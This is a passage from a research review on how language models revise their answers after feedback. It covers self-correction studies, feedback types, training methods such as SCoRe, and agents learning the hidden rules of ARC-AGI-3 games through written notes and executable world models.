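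Bilal and colleagues' worked example shows how unreliable the criticism can be. In a geometry problem where sides AB and BC of a triangle are equal, one of the model's eight solutions initially reached the correct answer, 28°. In the second round, the criticism introduced a right angle that isn't in the problem. The corrected version treated the wrong pair of angles as equal and arrived at 28° anyway. Another solution was right after the second and third rounds and wrong after the fourth. Five of the eight ended with the correct answer, so the vote among them still gave the right answer.

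### Does this conflict with the results on code?

In Verma's experiments, small code models did better with fresh attempts than when they saw their failed programs, but Bilal and colleagues' models did better when they revised. Model size can't explain the difference, since both studies used models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both also included Qwen2.5 models.

The studies measured success differently. Verma counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests, so every copy of a failed program wasted an attempt. In a vote, copying a correct solution does no harm, but revision also applies to correct solutions and can make them wrong. Verma's models revised only failed programs, so they didn't run this risk. Verma also gave both conditions the same number of retries, while Bilal and colleagues gave revision thirteen times as many calls. The results are compatible, and neither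 study shows whether revision beats voting on mathematics when both use the same number of calls.

### Restating the task before correcting the answer

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Self-Thought. After its first answer, the model restates the task as a general template, rather than criticising the answer. The template lists the important quantities, the constraints and the type of problem. The model then solves the task again using the template and its earlier answer.

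One test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o-mini got 38.8% right at first. Self-Refine lowered its accuracy to 25.5%, because it made 63% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 18% of the wrong ones. Self-Thought raised accuracy to 87.8%, making 5% of the right answers wrong and correcting 83% of the wrong ones.

Gains were smaller for reasoning models. Averaged over five tasks, Self-Thought raised o3-mini from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%, while Self-Refine lowered them to 70% and 61%. Both models date from early 2025 and are far behind the best current ones, so these results may not apply to newer models. Two of the five tasks had only thirty competition problems each, so one more correct answer raises the score on that task by 3.3 points.

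Wan and colleagues found that replacing the template with a plain summary of the problem worked much less well, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the gain. None of their three alternative designs keeps the template but hides the first answer, so a good description of the task might have worked just as well in a fresh attempt. Self-Thought matched or beat self-consistency on o3-mini, but they counted one round of correction as equal to one sample, even though each round takes two model calls, one for the template and one for the new solution.

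In a variant for weaker models, GPT-4o-mini supplied the template, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 28% to 62% on average. Wan and colleagues picked the template at random from those that had led GPT-4o-mini to a correct answer, so this variant uses outside information about what works.

### Training a model to revise its own answers

A model can also learn when to change its answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. They used the model's own successful revisions or paired wrong solutions with right ones, and sometimes added examples in which both answers were right. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning instead. The table shows results on MATH, with b and c calculated from the published changes.

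| Training | First answer | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% |
| Own successful revisions | 55.4% | 35.4% | 12.1% | 41.2% |
| Own revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 54.0% |
| Wrong and right solutions paired | 52.4% | 6.9% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| Pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
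| SCoRe | 60.0% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

Training only on successful revisions taught the model to make changes but not when to make them. In the fifth row, the added examples had the opposite effect, and the model neither spoiled right answers nor fixed wrong ones. Training on pairs of solutions also made the model better at correcting the fixed set of errors it had trained on, but worse at correcting the errors it made itself as training went on.

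Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts avoids that mismatch, but ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't teach self-correction. The model could earn the same reward on its training problems by fixing a bad first answer or by writing a good first answer and keeping it, and in practice it learned to keep its first answers.

SCoRe addresses this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers move away from those of the original model. The model can then improve only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adds a bonus to the second reward:

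α × (r₂ − r₁).

The bonus is α if the model corrects a wrong answer, −α if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. Accuracy rose from the first answer to the second by 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from changing far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts at an equal number of samples, which Bilal and colleagues did not. Voting over 32 fresh solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. They measured this advantage in a model trained for exactly this kind of revision, and for only one round of it. In Jhaveri and colleagues' retries after fine-tuning on the number game, by contrast, the model was told each time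 that its answer was wrong.

Later methods train smaller models to verify and correct their answers. Wan and colleagues tested three of these methods on the thirty problems of AIME 2024. In the first revision, a model trained with reinforcement learning by the S²R method corrected one wrong answer and changed three right answers to wrong ones. A model trained on its own corrections by the STaSC method corrected none and changed three from right to wrong. A model trained with SuperCorrect, which also uses a larger model's solution templates, changed no answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These counts are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that training for self-correction doesn't guarantee that a model will rarely change right answers to wrong ones on hard new problems.

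## How much the content of feedback matters

A model that reviews its own answer often can't tell whether the answer is wrong. Someone else can tell it only that the answer failed, or also explain what is wrong. Yen and colleagues compared these kinds of feedback across 16 recent models and seven benchmarks, using fresh attempts at the same tasks as the control.

Seq@K is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. Pass@5 is the share it solves within five independent attempts, so subtracting it from Seq@5 gives the net effect of the feedback and of seeing the earlier attempts.

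The models received one of three kinds of feedback:

- Binary feedback tells the model only that its attempt failed.
- Raw verifier feedback is the grader's own output, such as the failed tests or a verdict on each requirement.
- Critic feedback is a comment by a language model, which can be the same model that made the attempt. The critic may or may not see the grading criteria.

### Requirements that a model cannot guess

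The clearest comparison uses 30 tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, such as reviewing a podcast for ethical problems. Each task has a list of requirements, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first attempt failed and calculated what percentage of them the model's best attempt met.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Binary feedback | Critic without criteria | Critic with criteria |
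|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1 | 33.9 | 44.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8 | 28.5 | 42.0 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9 | 34.8 | 30.7 | 72.2 |
| All five | 36.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

Fresh attempts "repaired" over a third of the failed requirements even though the model had not been told of the failure, because answers vary and the measure uses the best one. Binary feedback did no better, and neither did feedback from a critic that had to guess the grading criteria. Feedback from a critic that had the criteria doubled the repair rate.

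For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the informed critic was the same model that wrote the answers, so a more capable critic can't explain the gain. The informed critic also gave these two models direct instructions, while the uninformed one asked leading questions. But both critics asked the other three models questions, and the criteria still added 28 to 42 points.

A modest difference in how often a model repairs a single requirement can become a large difference in how often it solves the whole task. Suppose a first attempt fails three requirements and the model repairs each one independently. It would repair all three about 5% of the time at the fresh-attempt rate of 0.365, and about 40% of the time at the informed-critic rate of 0.738. The actual results are similar, with these five models solving 3% to 13% of the tasks in five fresh attempts and 27% to 50% with an informed critic.

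### A bare failure notice in coding

Binary feedback was more useful in programming, but only to some models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts on harder versions of two familiar benchmarks. "Test details" means the model saw up to two failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs.

| Benchmark and model | Fresh attempts | Binary feedback | Test details |
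|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| MBPP Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| MBPP Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| MBPP Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| HumanEval Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

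Telling Sonnet 4.6 that its code had failed raised its score by 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other, while the same notice changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out for itself why its code failed. The notice also rules out the model's first reading of the problem, which the model may keep repeating when it starts afresh.

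In Verma's placebo condition, by contrast, small code models did worse when shown a failed program and a failure notice than when they made fresh attempts. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found no type of feedback that beat fresh attempts for models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A failure notice seems to help when the model can find the fault by itself once it knows there is one. Sonnet can often do this with a program, but it is much harder to do when the fault is a missing requirement that the task never mentioned.

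### Revisions that change nothing or break something

Some revisions fail because the model submits the same answer again. In the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the previous attempt, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an unchanged program.

One problem required a function that checks several bank accounts for a negative balance. The tests used the name "any_account_below_zero", which appeared only in the feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash submitted its first program three times in a row. Its fourth attempt mentioned the mismatch but attributed it to a copy-paste error in the problem and kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was the first program again. Sonnet 4.6 also chose a wrong name at first, but changed it after one round of feedback and passed. Yen and colleagues left this problem and 14 others like it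 out of the coding scores, because a model could pass them only by guessing a name or reading it in the feedback.

The text of the failed program may encourage such repeats. Gumaan found that very small models, when they always chose the most probable token, reproduced a failed call exactly in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, and in no cases before seeing it fail. Nobody has run that test on Qwen3 Coder Flash, so the explanation remains a guess for larger models.

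Other revisions change the wrong part of the answer. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who had to decline unrelated questions, and a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The feedback was that the model should have declined the question. GPT-5.2 still answered it in all five attempts and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal in its third attempt, and passed in its fourth.

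To find out how common this was, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It labelled 22% as satisfying none of the requests, 34% as satisfying some and 44% as satisfying all. A second Claude model agreed with these labels in 80% of a sample, though less often on the specialist tasks. Three of the models studied were also Claude models, but the annotator was not told which model had written each revision.

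Many revisions that satisfied all the feedback still failed, because they broke a requirement that had passed before. GPT-5.2's review of the podcast failed four of 18 requirements at first. By the fourth attempt it failed only the requirement to flag damaging generalisations about groups. The fifth attempt flagged these, but it also proposed rewrites of passages too serious for the reviewer to rewrite, which broke a requirement the previous two attempts had met.

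Such breakage was uncommon, and informed feedback did not make it more common. When a critic knew the criteria, the best attempt on the specialist tasks failed 2.1% of the requirements that the first attempt had met, compared with 2.2% when the attempts were independent. These figures don't include requirements broken in the other attempts. Breakage matters mainly because one broken requirement out of 18 is enough to fail the task.

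Replacing these models' earlier attempts with a summary made almost no difference in coding, but it lowered success by 6.1 points on the specialist tasks and by 14.4 points on a medical benchmark. Gumaan's small models, in contrast, became less likely to repeat a failed call when a short description replaced that call.

### Which models gain from feedback

A model that gains a lot from extra fresh attempts does not necessarily gain a lot from feedback. Yen and colleagues calculated both gains over the first attempt's success rate for 26 model-benchmark pairs. The rank correlation between them was −0.08.

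This correlation supports only weak conclusions. Its 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. In eleven of the 26 pairs, fresh attempts added nothing because the tasks were too hard to solve without help. On an instruction-following benchmark, all seven models scored between 93% and 100% with feedback, so their gains mostly reflect their starting scores.

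This is clearer in the coding results. On HumanEval Pro, the gap between the best and worst of the four models was 10.8 points with fresh attempts and 51.7 points with test details. Gemini 3 Flash ranked last with fresh attempts but second with test details.

The difference matters when choosing a model. Yen and colleagues simulated picking one of the four models based on its results on ten HumanEval Pro problems, then giving it test details on other problems. Models picked by their fresh attempts solved 70.8% of those other problems on average, compared with 96.8% for models picked by their success within three attempts with feedback.

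### Whether informed feedback gives away the answer

A critic that knows the grading criteria can tell the model how to meet them, in which case a higher score reflects following instructions more than reasoning. Some of the criteria seem impossible to guess. In one task, a strength coach for women receives a request from a man on a netball team. The model has to refuse and give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused in every attempt but kept citing the netball team, so it failed all five times despite the feedback.

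Test details also reveal part of what the tests check. The prompt told models not to write code for the particular cases shown, but Yen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how well models do with that information. They defend informed feedback by arguing that people who use a model can usually explain what was inadequate about its answer. That is a good reason to measure it, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the requirements and how much from revising well. Separating the two would require putting the same criteria in the first prompt and letting the model make fresh attempts.

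*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating them. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 grades each answer, which passes only if it satisfies every item on the checklist. A model gives up to five answers to each problem, and between answers it either receives no guidance or sees the items it failed. The table shows the percentage of problems passed by six of the 34 models.

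| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no guidance | Fifth answer, failed items shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, the models hardly improved, as in most of the self-correction experiments. When given the items they had failed, most of the large models passed nearly everything. GPT-5 was an exception, finishing 19 points below Claude Opus 4.1 even though its first answers were much better.

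In another condition, the model saw the complete checklist but no verdicts, so it had to work out which items it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B 48.2%. Both models improved about two thirds as much as they did when shown the failed items. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting.

A simpler reading is that the models learned what a full answer had to contain. Lee and colleagues generated most of the checklists from a reference answer, so the items may also have revealed part of that answer. Huang and colleagues raised a similar objection to Self-Refine.

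When Lee and colleagues showed models only half of the checklist items, the models fixed the problems they were told about and mostly missed the others, so the feedback evidently did not prompt them to search more widely. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may explain this. After its first answer, the model wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens and used them to check that the existing answer was consistent instead of looking for another approach.

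How much a model can find without help depends on the kind of fault. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models improve flawed responses with and without the user's feedback, then checked whether they had resolved the issue the feedback raised. In its more natural set of examples, a large model resolved 89% of the issues with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with it and 26% without it. The large model could therefore find most of these faults itself, unlike the missing items in *RefineBench*.

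### Feedback that is nearly complete

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether informed feedback gives away the answer, in which case every model that receives it should succeed. It tested five models, including Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, to explain the mistake. Software replaced any mention of the final answer with the word "masked". The tested model could try again up to ten times, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in view.

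Explanations helped more than binary feedback. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on competition mathematics and 96.5% on the GPQA science questions, 26.7 and 10.6 points more than with binary feedback. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and every model scored below its target, an estimate of the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. On competition mathematics, the best models ended 15 to 25 points below their targets.

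GPQA questions have four options, so a program that crossed out each rejected option would get every question right by the fourth attempt. With binary feedback and up to ten retries, Llama 4 Maverick still ended at about 86%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues saw models return to the same one or two options even after being told those options were wrong.

Another model, o4-mini, classified why the two Claude models still failed some questions at the end. Depending on the question set, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the Claude models not using good feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the labels. The 100% figure is for competition mathematics and covers only a few problems, since that set has just thirty.

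Some of this resistance may have been reasonable. In one example the paper classes as resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Green Revolution and kept answering wheat. It cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat, which is a good reason. The feedback was to look for an earlier crop, but it included no evidence that there was one. Models were also not told that the writer of the feedback knew the correct answer, so they had some grounds for trusting their own judgement.

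Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looked for causes and ruled out several. Resistance did not depend on how many steps a problem needed or how well known its subject was, and different models resisted on different questions. Confidence did predict it. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the probability of group C. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from almost nothing at low entropy to between 40% and 80% at high entropy.

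This may be partly circular, because the prompt for the 50 samples already contained the earlier answer and the feedback. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time was therefore already resisting the feedback. Asking the models about it revealed little, since their responses expressed understanding of the feedback in over 95% of cases, but they then often repeated the mistake.

Raising the randomness of the models' output made their answers more varied but barely more accurate. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already tried worked better, though the models still fell short of their targets. Part of that gain may come from drawing many more answers.

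Training can reduce the resistance. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) paired a student model with a teacher model, and gave only the teacher the solution. A check found the solution in only 0.3% of the teacher's messages, although it would not have caught a strong hint. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word after a precise correction. The researchers then trained it on mathematics problems, rewarding it for reaching the right answer within the conversation. With a teacher's help, its score on language puzzles rose from 42% to 56%, while ordinary training on single answers left it at 42%. They warn that such training might also make a model too willing to agree.

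The newest models seem to have little trouble using exact feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a required number of words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, for instance how many words to add, and the model could revise up to eight times. Averaged over three types of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5 99.0%, and the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, 17.4%. Since the feedback listed every violation, the differences between these models come from how they write and revise.

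Model size explains only part of the difference in how well models revise. When Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen3 14B revised the same Qwen drafts to reach an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. All four models in this comparison did better with another model's drafts than with their own. Differences in draft quality can't easily explain this, because Llama did better on Qwen's drafts while Qwen did slightly better on Llama's. Models would show this pattern if they preferred their own text, or if their first drafts tended to contain the errors they are bad at fixing.

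Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the current draft and its feedback. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but the final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%, for Llama and 5 points, to 8%, for GLM. On other tasks and models, deleting the history sometimes made repetition worse.

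## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

In Jiang, Liu and colleagues' writing tasks, a program gave the model an exact list of the rules each draft had broken. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small computer games, the player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to infer both from how the screen changes after each move.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what it learned earlier.

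Every action is also an experiment, and every experiment counts against the score. Let h be the number of actions that the median person needed, among those who completed the level, and a the number that the model needed. The score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, in proportion to their number, so completing only the first of six levels at human speed earns 1/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or 4.8% of the game. A score near zero can therefore hide some progress. Reasoning and running code cost nothing.

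Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two people completed. It published 25 games and hid 110. Half of the hidden games form the "semi-private" set used for official scores, and the other half are for a competition. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them. To show how little a public score can mean, the Foundation released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

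### Three ways to misread a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs of the two models on public games. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and two steps later it observed that another key applied the paint. It never combined these observations into a strategy for reproducing the pattern, and it scored zero.

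Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. In ls20, the player carries a symbol and has to change it to match a target. GPT-5.5 took the game for Breakout, in which a bat bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and also scored zero. ARC Prize found that models mistook games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others in the same way. The model notices that one part of the screen resembles a familiar game, builds a theory of the whole game from that resemblance, and spends its actions testing features that the real game doesn't have.

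Wason's students kept getting positive results because every sequence that fit their guess also fit the true rule. In ls20, by contrast, a test of the Breakout theory should usually fail because the two games have so little in common. A model that keeps the theory is therefore probably failing to use evidence it has already received.

The remaining failure was completing a level with a mistaken theory of the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character, when the game actually has a second character that the player can switch to. That success gave it no evidence against the theory. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but the mistaken theory turned into "click each target to fill it", and Opus never recovered.

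Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often the wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right idea but less likely to stay with it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.2-Chat lost category games by switching between hypotheses in much the same way.

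ARC Prize gives examples of each failure but no counts. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the staff ran it in a separate mode that made it describe its thinking. The official score doesn't come from those runs.

### Forgetting that looks like stubbornness

The software around a model, or harness, controls what the model sees at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's confusion to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

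OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the conversation gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The model's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%, and OpenAI gave no semi-private score with the new settings.

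Lost memory may therefore explain some of the apparent failures to revise. A model that no longer has access to its reasons for rejecting Breakout may well propose it again, which looks like stubbornness in a transcript. Similarly, a model that has lost its reasons for settling on mirrors may return to Tetris and appear indecisive. But OpenAI tested only its own model, so the result doesn't show how much Opus 4.7 had lost in this way.

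This effect is the opposite of Verma's finding that small code models did better when they could not see their failed programs. The results differ because a model retrying a programming problem still has the full problem statement, so it loses little when its failed program is hidden. ARC-AGI-3 has no problem statement, so a player that forgets its past moves and conclusions knows nothing about the game.

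OpenAI introduced the two settings one after the other and reports that each helped, but it published a score only for both together, so we don't know how much each contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard set-up without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison fair.

### Scores on the hidden games

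ARC Prize later began to report both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, compared two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores in percent at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks.

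| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest thinking setting, far more than it scored at the highest setting without the adapter. Extra thinking helped a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, perhaps because without the adapter the model spent much of that thinking rediscovering what it had already worked out.

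Surprisingly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. A model that can't reason privately has to think in its visible reply, which can remain available on the next turn, and this may have made up for the lack of private reasoning. But the adapter still added more than 60 points at the no-reasoning setting, where there should have been little hidden reasoning to keep, so compaction may matter a good deal on its own.

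At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average, so it did not get these scores by trying everything. In the Standard harness, it wrote dense notes, using its own shorthand for object positions, the effects of controls and the remaining steps.

By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, without specifying the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, which lets models keep their reasoning, and 70.3% in the Standard harness, where they have to rely on their notes. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. The best models therefore score nearly the same with the adapter but differ by more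 than 30 points in the Standard harness.

The competition is also harder because entries must run offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight Qwen model. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, so that a hypothesis stays rejected after the conversation in which they ruled it out is gone. Frieder credits the score to many design choices together rather than any single one.

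### Writing the rules as a program

Notes can be vague, and a model can add a sentence that contradicts an earlier one without detecting the conflict. Several teams have therefore had agents write the rules of a game as a program, called an executable world model. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version that scored 58.1% on the public games with GPT-5.5.

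Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, developed the idea further. Their system has four operations, which the agent can use in whatever order it likes:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen, the action and anything the program has stored from earlier.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and reports each wrong prediction.
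3. The agent searches inside the program for actions that would complete the level or test an unclear rule. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the chosen actions one at a time. If the real screen differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest and shows the agent what happened.

For a program P and a history of t moves, the second operation computes the set of mismatches

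M(P) = {i < t : the screen P predicts after move i differs from the screen observed}.

The program passes only if this set is empty. The procedure resembles the propose-and-refine loops used for rule induction, except that the agent collects its own examples and uses up actions to get each one.

The replay prevents revisions that fit the newest evidence but no longer fit earlier evidence, as one case from ar25 shows. Without the replay, Claude Opus 4.8 revised its program to identify which piece was active. Predictions on the current level improved, but the share of the whole history that the program reproduced fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the replay, its final program reproduced 99.6%. The agent without the replay was quite willing to revise, but a model that looks only at its latest failure would have no way to detect that a revision had made its program worse on earlier evidence.

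Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and tested each version with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people needed the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No comparison while acting | 52.4% |

Comparing predictions with outcomes while acting mattered most. In one level of ls20, the agent wrongly assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. Without the comparison, it took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without the comparison came after a prediction had failed within the same plan. The agent failed to respond to evidence, partly because the software no longer interrupted a plan to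 show it that something was wrong.

On all 25 public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, to 99.2%. In July, the same team's *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* had reported a similar score, but the team had used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises a score by itself. The 99.2% result, reported in September, used one model throughout.

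Schema also helped in DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules, where the screen is a short string of characters and a wrong answer can lose the player a life. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it, and lost 34 lives instead of 96. In one game, the agent with Schema tried strings with different letter orders and counts before it risked an answer, and found a rule that the agent without Schema had missed. At maximum effort, the gap was only two games, with 21 wins with Schema and 19 without it.

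### Whether the program is necessary

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, regular simplification and replay, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) adds them one by one. All four versions ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could write and run temporary code:

- The text version had to keep only a written description of the game.
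- The program version also had to maintain a program of the rules, in any form it liked.
- The simplification version received regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verification version also had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, with templates and checking programs to help.

The simplification prompts target a fault that Qiu and colleagues saw in GPT-4, which added an exception whenever an example didn't fit. The table gives percentage scores on the public games, from one run of each.

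| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

A program alone helped little, and with GPT-5.5 it did worse than text. Simplification helped in three of the four settings but not in the weakest, where the agent may have been rearranging a theory that was not yet sound. Verification always scored highest, sometimes by less than a point, and used about two to three times as many tokens as text. This version also received the templates, so its lead isn't due to the replay alone.

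*Schema* reports a similar result for unchecked programs. An agent that had a program but didn't check it while acting scored 52.4%, below the 58.8% for prose. Ten games are too few to conclude much from that difference, but both studies suggest that a program helps mainly when something tests it. Without a test, the agent can plan confidently from a wrong model of the game.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model Rodionov tried, he compared only text and verification, using a later version of the harness. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with text scoring 96.0% and verification 98.8%. At the next setting down, text scored 92.3% and left five levels unsolved, while verification scored 99.0%. The model therefore didn't need the required program to complete every level at maximum effort, though the program still raised its score at both settings.

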